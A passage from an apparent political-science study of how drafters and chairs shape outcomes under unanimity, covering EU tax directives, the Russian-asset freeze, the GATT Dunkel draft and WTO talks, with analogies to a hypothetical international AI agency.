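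The Commission's monopoly on drafting is also less complete than it looks. Junge and König (2007), in *What's Wrong With EU Spatial Analysis?*, note that the Commission starts many laws because the Council or Parliament asked it to. But it may alter a proposal until the Council has acted, and may withdraw it within limits that the EU's Court of Justice set in 2015. In a list of proposals to withdraw or modify, the European Commission (2015) complained that changes to one text had "denatured the substance" of the original.

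The power to withdraw is most useful to a drafter who wants less change than the governments do. On the AI scale used earlier, with the status quo at 10, the United States at 30 and China at 50, suppose a secretariat wants 20. The two governments can agree to rewrite its draft to 35. The secretariat prefers 10 to 35, so it would withdraw the draft, which in effect makes it a third veto holder. To prevent this, the governments would have to stop at 30.

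A drafter who wants more change has less room to shape the outcome. In the previous section's example of seven governments, with the status quo at 0, a Commission that wants 9 gets just under 2, and so does one that wants 3. Similarly, in Junge and König's illustration, the outcome under unanimity is the same whether the Commission, the Parliament or the Council's president drafts the proposal.

### The minimum tax on large companies

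One major tax directive did pass in about a year, though the Commission had designed little of it. In October 2021, 137 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, ran the talks. The other half of the deal, Pillar One, was to give countries more rights to tax very large companies that sell to their residents. Ireland, Estonia and Hungary had stayed out of a preliminary agreement in July and joined only at the end.

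The OECD published model rules on 20 December 2021, and two days later the Commission proposed a directive that followed them closely. Its main addition was to cover large groups that operate in a single country, because taxing only cross-border groups might have breached EU rules on freedom of establishment.

France held the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, and wanted a quick agreement. In March 2022 Estonia, Malta, Poland and Sweden still had objections. The French compromise delayed the start to the end of 2023 and let countries home to twelve or fewer of the affected groups wait up to six years longer. By April only Poland still objected, and it wanted a binding link to Pillar One. Poland dropped its objection on 17 June, the day the Council approved the Polish plan for spending EU pandemic recovery money. The timing suggests a trade but doesn't prove one. At the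 same meeting Hungary, which had not objected in April, announced a veto.

The deal with Hungary was more open. Hungary was also blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine, and the other governments had to decide whether to approve its €5.8 billion recovery plan and how much of its regional funding to suspend over corruption concerns. On 12 December 2022 the ambassadors settled all of this together. Hungary dropped both vetoes, and the others approved its plan and suspended €6.3 billion rather than the €7.5 billion the Commission had recommended. Poland briefly held up the last step before the directive became law in mid-December.

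The Commission's draft thus turned a deal that governments had made elsewhere into legal text. The 15 percent rate came from the OECD, and the French presidency wrote the main concessions on timing. Governments lifted the last vetoes because of money unrelated to company tax.

Trading across issues like this can create a winset where none existed, but this trade depended on a difference in voting rules. The other governments could decide on Hungary's money by qualified majority, so they could offer Hungary something it couldn't get without their agreement. An AI agency would have no equivalent leverage if the United States and China could veto everything, including penalties against themselves.

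Hungary's veto was also becoming less useful. In September 2022 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain said they would introduce the tax on their own if necessary. Under the OECD rules, a country that applies the tax can collect from a group's local companies what other countries have left uncollected. If Hungary had blocked the directive, other countries could still have taxed the profits it wanted to shelter. That prospect widened the range of proposals every government would accept, which nothing in the Commission's draft could have done.

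Unanimity now protects the directive, because a government that regrets it would need a Commission proposal and the consent of all the other governments to repeal it.

### The financial transaction tax

The Commission had no worldwide agreement to copy when it proposed a tax on trading in shares, bonds and derivatives. According to the European Commission (2018), it had been exploring a global tax with the G20, a group of large economies, since 2009. No global tax followed, and on 28 September 2011 the Commission proposed one for the EU alone. Leading opponents included the United Kingdom, home of Europe's largest financial centre, and Sweden, whose own transaction tax had driven trading abroad in the 1980s. The legal news service Out-Law reported that when the Council discussed the proposal in June 2012, it had too little support to proceed.

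Supporters then turned to enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets nine or more countries adopt a law that binds only them. On 22 January 2013 the Council authorised eleven countries to proceed, and the Commission sent them a new draft in February. The United Kingdom challenged the authorisation in court and lost.

According to Baert's European Parliament briefing, *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*, the new draft had the same scope and aims as the old one. It set minimum rates of 0.1 percent on most trades and 0.01 percent on derivatives. Every participating government still had to agree to it.

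The procedure had removed the vetoes of the governments most opposed, which in the model should have widened the winset, but the remaining governments still didn't agree. Estonia left in March 2016. In December 2019 Germany's finance minister, Olaf Scholz, circulated a much narrower text, based on a French tax on buying shares in large companies. Austria objected that this would hit small savers and spare speculators. A participating government had by then taken over the drafting from the Commission, but it couldn't secure agreement either.

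In June 2023 the Commission said an agreement was unlikely in the short term. In October 2025 the tax came first on its list of proposals to withdraw within six months, which the Council of the EU circulated. Members of the European Parliament complained about the withdrawal to the tax commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express frustration at European Commission's withdrawal of five proposals*. A listed proposal formally ends only when the Commission approves the withdrawal and publishes it. In 2025 those steps took almost eight months, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). But the tax has no political chance of being adopted. In a July 2026 resolution, *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026), the European Parliament blamed a lack of consensus among governments.

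Parliament also counted at least seven member states with their own transaction taxes, which differed in scope and rate. This helps explain why the willing governments failed to agree. Without a common tax, a government that wanted the revenue could still pass a national law and write it to suit its own banks. The more governments did this, the less they had to gain from a compromise with ten others. Also, no one offered the doubters a side payment on the scale of Hungary's.

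Other tax proposals have also failed or stalled. The EU has exempted financial services from VAT since 1977, and according to Parliament, reform proposals from 2007 failed because governments couldn't agree unanimously. A September 2023 proposal to let small companies apply the tax rules of their head office's country was still waiting for a Council decision in July 2026, more than two years after Parliament approved it. The Commission's withdrawal list includes four more tax proposals, one of which would have let the Commission define some terms in VAT law.

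One recent success was a December 2024 directive that speeds up refunds of excess tax on cross-border investments. Almost every government could see a benefit in less paperwork. The model predicts this contrast with the failed proposals. Better drafts might still have saved some of those proposals, since nobody can observe how governments would have responded to them.

### Choosing the rule along with the text

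A Commission proposal also names the treaty article that serves as its legal basis, and that article determines how the governments vote. Denmark lost its veto over car emissions in 1987 when the Commission switched to a different article. Because the legal basis is part of the proposal, the governments can replace it only by unanimity. A single government that would lose its veto can't insist on a different article, but it can go to court after the Council adopts the law.

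The Commission has few such ways to avoid unanimity on tax, because the treaty article that allows majority votes on the internal market excludes it. Pierre Moscovici, then the tax commissioner, told Parliament that the Commission was looking at another possible legal basis for majority voting, according to International Tax Review's *Debate on circumventing national vetoes on EU taxation policies gathers steam*. Governments still adopted the minimum tax by unanimity.

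The Commission had more success in December 2025 with frozen Russian money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was a foreign policy sanction, so all 27 governments had to renew it every six months, and Hungary had threatened to refuse. On 12 December the Council adopted a separate ban on returning the money. The ban relied on Article 122, which permits "measures appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

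Besides removing two vetoes, the change reversed the effect of a failure to agree, which would have released the money under the sanctions but keeps it frozen under the new regulation. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, lists three conditions for release: Russia must end the war, pay Ukraine reparations and stop posing a serious economic risk to the EU. The Council can then end the ban by qualified majority, but only on a proposal from the Commission, so the Commission can keep the money frozen by not making one. The first annual review is due by 31 December 2026.

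This is a much stronger position than the Commission has in tax. It drafted the measure, chose a rule under which it could pass, and gained the power to block its repeal. It still needed a large majority of governments to want the same thing, and it couldn't use the method for everything. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, argued that Article 122 could also support a loan to Ukraine from the frozen money. The leaders instead agreed on a €90 billion loan through the EU budget, mainly because of worries about liability and the guarantees governments would have had to give.

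#### The legal objections

The regulation rests on an economic argument. In its recitals, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) states that growth in the median member state in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year lower than forecast before the invasion, and that government support for energy bills came to more than €365 billion. It argues that if Russia got its reserves back, it would spend them on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, which would do further economic damage.

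Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp reject this reasoning in *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Their main objection rests on Article 40 of the Treaty on European Union, which prevents the EU's other powers from encroaching on foreign policy procedures. The Court of Justice decides such disputes by a measure's predominant purpose. Leichsenring and Popp observe that the new ban repeats the existing sanction almost word for word, and they find it hard to see how the same freeze could be foreign policy in one text and economic policy in the other. They add that the EU had never before based sanctions on Article 122.

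Bruno Immanuel Striebel commented on the article that the Court has not yet interpreted Article 40 in its present form and has let the EU pursue foreign policy aims through other powers. Leichsenring agreed with both points but said that neither helps if foreign policy is the main aim. He also pointed out that the earlier Article 122 measures adopted because of the war all had end dates, while this one has only a review.

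The critics have the better argument about the Commission's purpose. Few people doubt that it chose Article 122 to get around Hungary and Slovakia, even though the economic harm is real. Some governments that supported the freeze were also uneasy. Kreilinger cites reports that Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta stated on the record that the decision should not become a precedent.

Russia's central bank asked the EU's General Court on 27 February 2026 to annul the regulation, according to Interfax (2026). Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) lists the case as T-150/26. In May the bank brought a second action, against the rules for the Ukraine loan, which allow the EU to use the frozen assets to service the debt. Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a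 report by Russian state media, describes a third action, filed on 15 September, against a July regulation that stops the bank from enforcing in other countries a Moscow court's award of nearly €200 billion against Euroclear. Leichsenring and Popp think a Russian victory very unlikely, but they warn that an outvoted member state could bring down the December regulation, and with it the security for the loan.

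Hungary lost a related case on 9 September 2026, in which it had challenged the use of revenues from the frozen assets to support Ukraine's armed forces. The General Court held that it had no jurisdiction because the decision followed directly from political choices in foreign policy (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026). Economic legislation is not exempt from review in this way, so by moving the freeze to Article 122, the Commission and the Council avoided the veto but gave the judges more to review.

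The same opportunity would arise in an AI agency whose charter required unanimity for permanent limits and a majority for emergencies. Deciding which rule applied to a proposal would give more power than drafting it. In 1945 the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto over procedural matters, claimed a veto over whether a matter is procedural. The United States and China would probably demand a similar veto over how the agency classified proposals.

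### What the data on 66 proposals can show

The dataset "Decisions in the European Union", built by Robert Thomson and colleagues, is the largest early attempt to measure influence over EU laws. It covers 66 Commission proposals that the Council discussed in 1999 and 2000, divided into 162 disputed issues. The researchers asked experts, mostly before the decision, to place the positions of the fifteen governments, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 for each issue. The experts also estimated how much each actor cared about the issue and what would happen if the proposal failed.

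Procedural models, like those in the earlier sections, predict outcomes from the rules on who proposes and who can veto. Compromise models largely ignore these rules and predict something like an average of all the positions, weighted by each actor's power and interest in the issue. Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König compared the two in *The European Union Decides* (2006) and found that compromise models predicted the actual outcomes more accurately. This suggests that governments usually look for a deal that most of them can accept, and that the formal right to draft proposals matters less than procedural models imply.

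Junge and König think earlier tests of the procedural models were unfair. Researchers had applied the models with too few dimensions and without information on how much each actor cared about the issues. They had also treated yes-or-no questions as if outcomes in between were possible. By Junge and König's count, earlier work had specified only one case in the dataset correctly. Junge and König therefore measured how much a procedural model's prediction changes when its assumptions change, first in 1,000 invented cases and then in the 48 real proposals with enough data.

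| Change to the model | Average shift, invented cases | Average shift, real proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A different agenda setter (Commission, Parliament or Council) | 1.7–1.8 points | 3.3–7.9 points |
| Voting weights left out | 3.1–3.9 points | 3.2–6.7 points |
| Differences in how much actors care left out | 7.1–7.8 points | 9.5–10.4 points |
| One dimension left out | 6.5–7.3 points | 8.5–18.0 points |

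In the real proposals, replacing the Commission with the Council as agenda setter changed the prediction by only 3.3 points out of 100, while treating yes-or-no questions as continuous changed it by about 14. Knowing what governments want, and which issues they might trade, evidently matters more than knowing who sets the agenda.

These figures, though, compare predictions with each other, not with actual outcomes. The averages also include many cases in which the choice of agenda setter could make no difference. The data may also be too imprecise to detect effects this small. When König and colleagues checked some of the estimates against a second set of interviews, 15 of 35 positions matched within 5 points and 13 more within 25. Three were 50 or more points apart. An error of 25 points would easily hide a drafter's advantage of three points.

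The selection of cases is a bigger problem for anyone interested in vetoes. The Council decided 23 of the 66 proposals by unanimity, including rules on cigarette taxes and VAT rates. But the dataset contains no proposals that failed or were still pending, so a draft like the financial transaction tax could not have been included. The data can show who gained from the deals that were reached, but not how often a drafter failed to find one.

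The evidence that the Council's presidency matters is clearer. The government that holds the presidency chairs the meetings and writes the compromise texts that replace the Commission's wording. Jelmer Schalk and colleagues (2007) and Thomson (2008) both used the dataset and found that a government did better when it held the presidency at the time of the final decision. This fits the minimum tax case, where the French presidency wrote concessions into the Commission's original text. It also fits bargaining models in which the last proposer has the advantage.

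### The dispute over treaty negotiations

When governments negotiate a new EU treaty, they again need unanimity, and the Commission loses its special right to propose. It may submit texts, but so may any government. These negotiations are a good test of whether a secretariat has influence through expertise and ideas alone.

Andrew Moravcsik's *A New Statecraft?* (1999) concludes that officials such as the Commission's president seldom influence the outcome of major European negotiations. It examines five, from the founding Treaty of Rome in the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s. In most of them, governments produced the proposals and brokered the compromises themselves, and the officials added little or intervened too late. Moravcsik argues that governments can get information and ideas with little effort compared with what is at stake. A large government can hire its own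 experts, and if one government doesn't suggest a workable compromise, another will.

He allowed one main exception, the Single European Act of 1986. For that act, the Commission combined hundreds of scattered market reforms into a single programme. National ministries, each responsible for its own part, had failed to do this.

Mark Pollack argued in *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda Setting in the European Community* (1997) that a secretariat's influence varies with circumstances that one can specify in advance. Its formal power depends on the voting rules and on how governments' preferences are distributed. That power is greatest when governments can adopt a text more easily than amend it, and when they are impatient for a decision. A secretariat without formal power can still have influence if it knows more than the governments do and they are unsure what they want or what would work.

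The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moravcsik mostly studied bargains in which the Commission had no drafting monopoly and governments were well informed, and Pollack would also expect the Commission to have little influence in those conditions. The one success Moravcsik found involved a technical programme that no government had put together, which is close to the kind of uncertainty that Pollack thinks gives the Commission influence. They disagree mainly about how common such gaps in governments' knowledge are.

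The minimum tax seems to fit Moravcsik's account, since the governments had already settled the substance at the OECD. The freeze on Russian assets fits Pollack's formal conditions, because governments could decide by majority, only the Commission could make proposals, and the governments were in a hurry. In an AI agency, the secretariat's influence would depend largely on whether governments could assess the most advanced systems without the agency's help. The United States and China have plenty of experts, so a secretariat would probably have less of an advantage over them than over smaller members.

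König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, tested the sources of power in the negotiations over the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, using more than 200 negotiated issues. They were unsatisfied with Moravcsik's view that the three largest economies dominate such negotiations, because it doesn't explain how those countries can dominate when even the smallest has a veto. They found signs that the European Parliament had some agenda-setting power on some kinds of issue, even though it had no seat in the negotiations. But Parliament's preferences were so close to those of the Council's presidency that König and Slapin often couldn't tell which had set the agenda.

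A government's own parliament may have mattered more than the first draft. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom to concede. If a parliament at home must ratify the treaty and would reject a weak deal, the other governments have reason to concede more. König and Slapin inferred roughly what the parties in each parliament wanted from opinion polls of their voters. On that measure, governments did best when they had a sceptical parliament and moderate divisions at home, and badly when the divisions were deep.

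## A director-general's text: the 1991 Dunkel draft in world trade talks

In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the Swiss director-general of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), put a complete draft treaty before more than 100 governments. Unlike the European Commission, he had no legal right to propose anything. The GATT was both a treaty and the small Geneva organisation that ran it, and the WTO replaced it in 1995. GATT members had been negotiating the Uruguay Round since 1986. These talks covered tariffs, farm subsidies and subjects new to trade law, such as services and patents.

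GATT's rules allowed members to decide by majority, with one vote each. Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, notes that the original agreement did not mention consensus, which developed through practice. But outvoting the United States or the European Community would have achieved little, because neither would have ratified a treaty it had voted against.

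### From a failed conference to a 441-page draft

Ministers met in Brussels in December 1990 to finish the Round. They had a 391-page secretariat draft full of square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The negotiating committee had only taken note of the draft, according to SUNS (1990), a Geneva news bulletin that follows trade talks from developing countries' perspective. The conference broke down, mainly because the Community would not cut farm support as deeply as the United States and other exporters demanded.

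The ministers then accepted a plan for continuing the talks from the conference's chair, Héctor Gros Espiell of Uruguay. SUNS's *MTN End Depends on Dunkel Consultations, Mandated Evaluation* (1990) reproduces his statement. Dunkel, who already chaired the committee when officials rather than ministers attended, would hold "intensive consultations" to seek agreement on every open issue. He would start from the Brussels draft and call the governments back when he thought the time was right.

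Dunkel's mandate was to help governments agree, and it gave him no authority to decide anything for them. But it put him in charge of the working text and the calendar, and gave him a reason to speak privately with every delegation.

In November 1991 Dunkel announced a timetable. Seven chairs, each responsible for a group of subjects, would negotiate at the same time in the GATT building, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was agreed (Raghavan 1991, *TNC Hears Dunkel's Assessment, Approves His "Strategy"*). On 20 December he presented the result, the Draft Final Act, and adjourned at once so that governments could study it over the New Year. The 441-page text soon became known as the Dunkel draft. Raghavan (1992), in *The Optimists and Pessimists on the Uruguay Round*, observed that Dunkel presented it as a single package but avoided calling it "take it or leave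 it".

Dunkel said that the negotiators had worked out most of the text themselves. Where they had failed, he and the group chairs picked a solution. He called this "arbitration and conciliation" and in January named it as the draft's main weakness. Raghavan's *One More Final Sprint to Success or Failure* (1992) reports that many developing countries first saw these solutions on 20 December.

Dunkel's boldest choice was to leave out an idea that the United States and the Community had discussed in the last weeks of 1991, a special category of farm subsidies that governments would have to cap but not cut. The American Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, calculated that this category would have exempted virtually all of the Community's new support programmes and most American ones. Dunkel's draft required governments to cut trade-distorting support to farmers by 20 percent, spending on export subsidies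 by 36 percent, and the volume of subsidised exports by 24 percent.

### Why governments found the package hard to reopen

*Dunkel Opens Way for Changes on Basis of U.S.-EC Accords* (Raghavan, 1992) describes Dunkel's plan for the next stage, which had four tracks. The first three were for filling in national tariff cuts, filling in commitments on services, and tidying the legal wording. On the fourth, governments could still change the draft, but those who wanted a change had to agree on it among themselves and bring it to Dunkel, who would find out whether everyone else consented.

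This made Dunkel's draft the default text. Before December, a government could keep a passage it disliked in brackets, but now it had to persuade all the others to remove it. Dunkel also discouraged detailed comments at the committee's meeting on 13 January, warning of an "uncontrollable unravelling of the package".

The package also tied the subjects together. A developing country could reject the new patent rules only by giving up the promised end of textile quotas, which many of these countries badly wanted. The final treaty kept this link by requiring governments to accept the agreement creating the WTO "as a whole" (GATT's *Final Act Embodying the Results of the Uruguay Round*).

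None of this protected the draft from a government prepared to reject all of it, or did much to protect it from the United States and the Community acting together. Raghavan, who was hostile to Dunkel's methods, predicted in January 1992 that the fourth track would serve mainly those two, and over the next two years it did. He wrote that in six years of such consultations, the other rich countries had gone along whenever the two agreed, and anyone still objecting had been isolated.

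### The Blair House accord

The Community rejected the farm chapter, and the target date of April 1992 passed. In May the Community reformed its own farm policy, lowering guaranteed prices and compensating farmers with direct payments. It now needed a treaty that would not restrict those payments. In November, in a related dispute over oilseeds, the United States threatened 200 percent duties on European goods, mainly French white wine.

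On 20 November 1992 American and Community negotiators reached a deal at Blair House in Washington. Riassuntini's glossary entry *Blair House Accord* summarises the deal's three changes to Dunkel's text. The cut in the volume of subsidised exports fell from 24 to 21 percent. Some direct payments to farmers became exempt from cuts. A "peace clause", which shielded subsidies from legal complaints while governments were reducing them, would last longer.

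France thought even this too harsh, and in 1993 the Community asked for more. The Cairns Group, fourteen farm exporters that included Australia, warned that any weakening would "seriously jeopardise" an acceptable result. But its members did not threaten a veto, as SUNS's *Weakening Blair House Will Jeopardise Outcome* (1993) reported. They had the formal power to stop the deal, but if they had used it they would have lost the farm reforms they had pursued for seven years.

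The Americans and Europeans made a second bargain in December 1993. According to India Environment Portal's *An appeasement for French farmers*, exporters could now measure their cuts from the higher sales of 1991–92. The bargain also loosened a rule that each country must let in imports equal to 3 percent of its consumption, rising to 5 percent. Countries could meet the rule across whole groups of products, so one that imported enough maize did not have to import wheat or barley.

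| Farm rule | Dunkel draft, December 1991 | Blair House, November 1992 | Final deal, December 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in volume of subsidised exports | 24% | 21% | 21%, starting from 1991–92 sales |
| Cut in spending on export subsidies | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Direct payments tied to limits on production | subject to cuts | exempt | exempt |
| Peace clause | shorter | six years | nine years |
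| Import quotas | converted to tariffs, then cut | same | same |

The change from 24 to 21 percent was small. A country that had exported 100 tonnes with subsidies could still subsidise 79 tonnes instead of 76. The exemption mattered far more, because it covered the payments around which the Community was rebuilding its farm policy, as well as a large American programme. It also brought back, in a similar form, the idea that Dunkel had kept out of the text for eleven months.

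### What happened to the other chapters

Governments changed the rest of the draft much less, and they were still editing it two years after Dunkel presented it. In November 1993 Peter Sutherland, who had succeeded Dunkel that July, told them to finish negotiating on the Draft Final Act texts by 13 December, two days before the committee was to approve the results (Raghavan (1993), in *DFA Texts to Be Closed on 13 December*).

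The patent rules and the ten-year timetable for ending textile quotas changed little. The draft's plan for a permanent trade organisation survived, though on the last day governments changed the organisation's name from the Multilateral Trade Organization to the World Trade Organization. They also kept a rule under which the findings of trade judges stand unless every member rejects them.

The exceptions again followed American and European concerns. In the final days, the United States won changes to the rules on anti-dumping duties, which countries impose on goods sold abroad below their normal price. One change required trade judges to defer more to the national authorities that set the duties. France and the Community refused to open their film and television markets.

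A director-general with no power to propose had therefore decided much of a treaty that affected every member's domestic law. The two largest powers rewrote some of the passages that hurt them most, and the other members mostly accepted the text.

### Did the draft make the deal?

Governments may simply have needed a single text to work from. Economists call a solution focal when people settle on it because each expects the others to. After December 1991, a government that wanted a different treaty would have had to persuade all the others to set aside the draft they already had. The Americans and Europeans wrote changes to Dunkel's farm chapter but never a rival one. But the draft's survival is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because much of the draft recorded compromises that negotiators had already struck, and these would probably have survived in anybody's text.

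A second possibility is that Dunkel knew things the governments didn't know about each other. John Odell, who studied WTO chairs, and Jonas Tallberg, who studied chairs in several organisations, both argue that a chair can break a deadlock because governments tell it in confidence what they could accept. Dunkel claimed such knowledge when he described his draft as "the most informed and conscientious evaluation of the level of consensus achievable". On farm subsidies, though, he either misjudged what the Community would accept or hoped to push it further. He seems to have had the least advantage over the powers whose consent mattered most, which fits Moravcsik's doubts about officials in European treaty talks.

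The consequences of delay explain when the talks ended better than they explain the terms of the deal. Several deadlines had passed without much harm to anyone. The December 1993 deadline held because the American president's authority to submit a trade deal to Congress for a vote without amendments was about to expire, and nobody could be sure that Congress would renew it.

That leaves American and European pressure. *US–EC Farm Trade Confrontation*, Anderson's paper on the Blair House accord, points out that budget problems were already pushing both sides to reform their farm policies. *Breaking the Deadlock*, a thesis on the farm talks, traces the central ideas of Dunkel's farm chapter, including the conversion of quotas into tariffs, to Reagan administration proposals. If that is right, Dunkel was partly choosing among American ideas and had less independence as a drafter than it appears.

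Richard Steinberg made the most forceful version of this argument in 2002. He described how the United States and the Community closed the Round by joining the WTO and withdrawing from the old GATT. A country that refused the new package would therefore lose its existing trading rights with the world's two largest markets. In the model's terms, the two powers did something no drafter could have done: they made the status quo worse for everyone else, which greatly widened the range of treaties the others would accept.

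Steinberg's account best explains why more than 100 governments agreed to the treaty, but it explains less about the treaty's contents. Washington and Brussels cared intensely about some chapters but could have accepted many versions of others, and they still needed a text on hundreds of technical questions. Without Dunkel, they would probably have reached a farm deal eventually, but the rest of the treaty would have taken longer and might well have contained less.

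### July 2008

The WTO's next round of talks, launched in Doha in 2001, shows how much Dunkel's success depended on the two powers. In July 2008 the director-general, Pascal Lamy, invited ministers to Geneva. The chairs of the groups on farming and industrial goods had issued new drafts that month, with formulas for cutting tariffs and subsidies.

After several days without much progress, Lamy gave a short compromise paper to seven participants: Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States. Its proposals included capping America's trade-distorting farm support at $14.5 billion a year. It also covered a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged, but they could exceed their old tariff ceilings only if imports had risen by 40 percent. India, with China's support, wanted a much lower trigger, which the United States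 feared would shut out ordinary growth in its exports.

The meeting collapsed on 29 July. Lamy told members that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list but that the talks had broken down over the nineteenth, the safeguard.

Lamy had most of Dunkel's advantages. Negotiators were working from one set of texts, he had spent days in private with the main governments, and everyone knew that an American election was close. The main difference was which governments could block a deal. In 1992 an agreement between the United States and the European Community was enough to win over the others, or at least to silence them. By 2008 India and China were prepared to refuse and could not be isolated. The deal also offered some governments only modest gains. High food prices had pushed American farm support down to roughly half the proposed cap, so the cap would have required little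 of the United States in the short run, and other governments had less reason to make concessions for it.

Lamy was also trying to finish in days. Dunkel's farm chapter failed when first presented too, and if he had needed an answer by January 1992, people would remember his draft as a failure. No deal like Blair House followed to save the 2008 texts, although parts of them came back later. In 2015, for instance, WTO ministers agreed to abolish farm export subsidies.

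### The 2026 ministerial conference and the retreat from chairs' texts

By 2026, a WTO drafter could struggle to get even a plan for more talks approved. In June 2025, members had appointed Petter Ølberg, Norway's ambassador, to "facilitate" discussions on reforming the organisation before a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. He reported no convergence in July, November or December, according to *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), a chronology by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe on Trade β Blog. He told members in a confidential document that they would not reach a reform deal in Yaoundé, according to Farge and Le Poidevin's *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows* (2025). Ølberg then drafted a ministerial statement and a plan for further work.

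His draft was the only reform text in the formal package for ministers, although the EU and Paraguay had submitted comparable drafts (South Centre's *Analytical Note on MC14 WTO Reform Package* (2026)). This privileged position did not help much. On 5 March the United States appeared to veto both documents, while China, the EU and Brazil were willing to work with them (Kanth's *US vetoes WTO reform texts amid mixed reactions from others* (2026)). India, Paraguay, Türkiye and several African countries objected that Ølberg had written the texts on his own responsibility. Five days later, Kanth reports, many members complained that the drafts went beyond anything they had agreed in the consultations.

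Dunkel had done the same thing openly. But he had put his own choices into a text of hundreds of pages that negotiators had largely worked out, so a government that rejected his choices would also lose much of what it wanted from the rest. Ølberg had found no convergence to build on, and governments would lose little by rejecting his plan.

A new draft appeared in Yaoundé on the night of 28 March, with changes to meet the concerns of the United States, India, Paraguay, Pakistan and Bangladesh (Kanth (2026), in *Draft declaration on WTO reform reflects concerns of five nations*). The conference still ended without an overall declaration. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) identifies the main impasse as a dispute over the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which the United States wanted to make long-term or permanent and Brazil would extend for only about two years. Bad drafting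 may therefore have had little to do with the outcome. In the WTO's *MC14 Chairperson's Summary* (2026), the conference's chair recommended afterwards that members adopt the reform declaration and work plan by May.

Trade β Blog's list of key events shows no such adoption. In June members appointed four ambassadors to lead talks on separate subjects, and in October they were still debating how to organise the discussion (Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026)). On 30 November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told the negotiating committee that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)).

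An ambassador who drafts also depends on a government at home. In February 2024 Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, produced a consolidated text on reforming the WTO's system for settling disputes. A week later, according to Trade β Blog's chronology, there were reports that Guatemala had dismissed him, and his talks ended. A director-general has more protection from a single government, but much less from a large power that objects to a secretariat having opinions at all.

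The United States now takes that view. In a paper to members, its trade office called the secretariat's role "fundamentally administrative, not substantive" and complained that officials had tried to influence the agenda and pressed for particular outcomes (USTR (2025)). The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) says the secretariat has no mandate to "set agendas" and rejects a "top-down, facilitator-led process" for talks on equal treatment of trading partners.

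The United States has since objected to quite minor tasks. In early October 2026 it criticised Okonjo-Iweala for agreeing to act as depositary (official keeper) of an electronic commerce agreement among 67 members, while the EU defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026)). Later that month the United States cautioned the chair of the dispute settlement talks against summarising members' views from informal meetings in future reports (Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026)).

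A chair uses such summaries to turn private conversations into a common draft, so this objection applies to the main advantage that Odell and Tallberg think a chair has. It also matters for an AI agency, where the United States would hold a veto over the charter as well as decisions. A government that objects to a chair summarising a meeting would probably not agree to let a director-general draft limits on its AI companies.

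## Rotating chairs: climate conferences and the Conference on Disarmament

Governments that would never give up a veto still let a chair run their meetings and often write the text they will decide on. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains this by the problems that arise when many governments bargain without a chair. Rival proposals crowd the agenda until it's hard to know where to start. Each government hides the most it would concede, because the others would push for it, and so they may overlook a deal that all of them would accept. A group that has to bargain with outsiders also needs someone to speak for it. Governments therefore give the chair three jobs, which Tallberg calls agenda management, brokerage and representation.

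Brokerage matters most for drafting. Delegations tell the chair in private what they could accept, and the chair writes a single negotiating text to replace the competing proposals. A chair who has done this for a while usually knows more about the members' limits than any member does. The chair can also call on the secretariat's technical and legal staff. Control of procedure adds to this advantage, because the chair decides when meetings begin and end, who speaks, whether talks take place in a full hall or a small room, and how to summarise the discussion.

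Tallberg expects chairs to use their position for themselves as well as for the group. A self-interested chair promotes the deal nearest its own ideal point among those every member would accept, as the drafter does in the spatial model. Unanimity leaves fewer such deals, so it limits what a chair can gain.

When the chair rotates among governments, each one tolerates some self-interest from the others because its own turn will come, and the end of the term limits the damage. The main drawback is discontinuity. When members elect a chair from one country, they worry more about control, so they may choose someone whose government has moderate or weak views, or appoint two co-chairs to watch each other. An international official is less likely to favour a particular government but usually wants more cooperation. Tallberg developed the theory mainly by studying the EU Council's six-month presidency,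 and found that the presidency affected both the efficiency of negotiations and the division of the gains (Tallberg 2009).

On this account, talks can fail because no deal is better for everyone than the status quo, or because such a deal exists but the governments miss it while bluffing. A good chair can help only in the second case. It is often hard to tell afterwards which case it was, but the UN climate conferences offer some unusually close comparisons.

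### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

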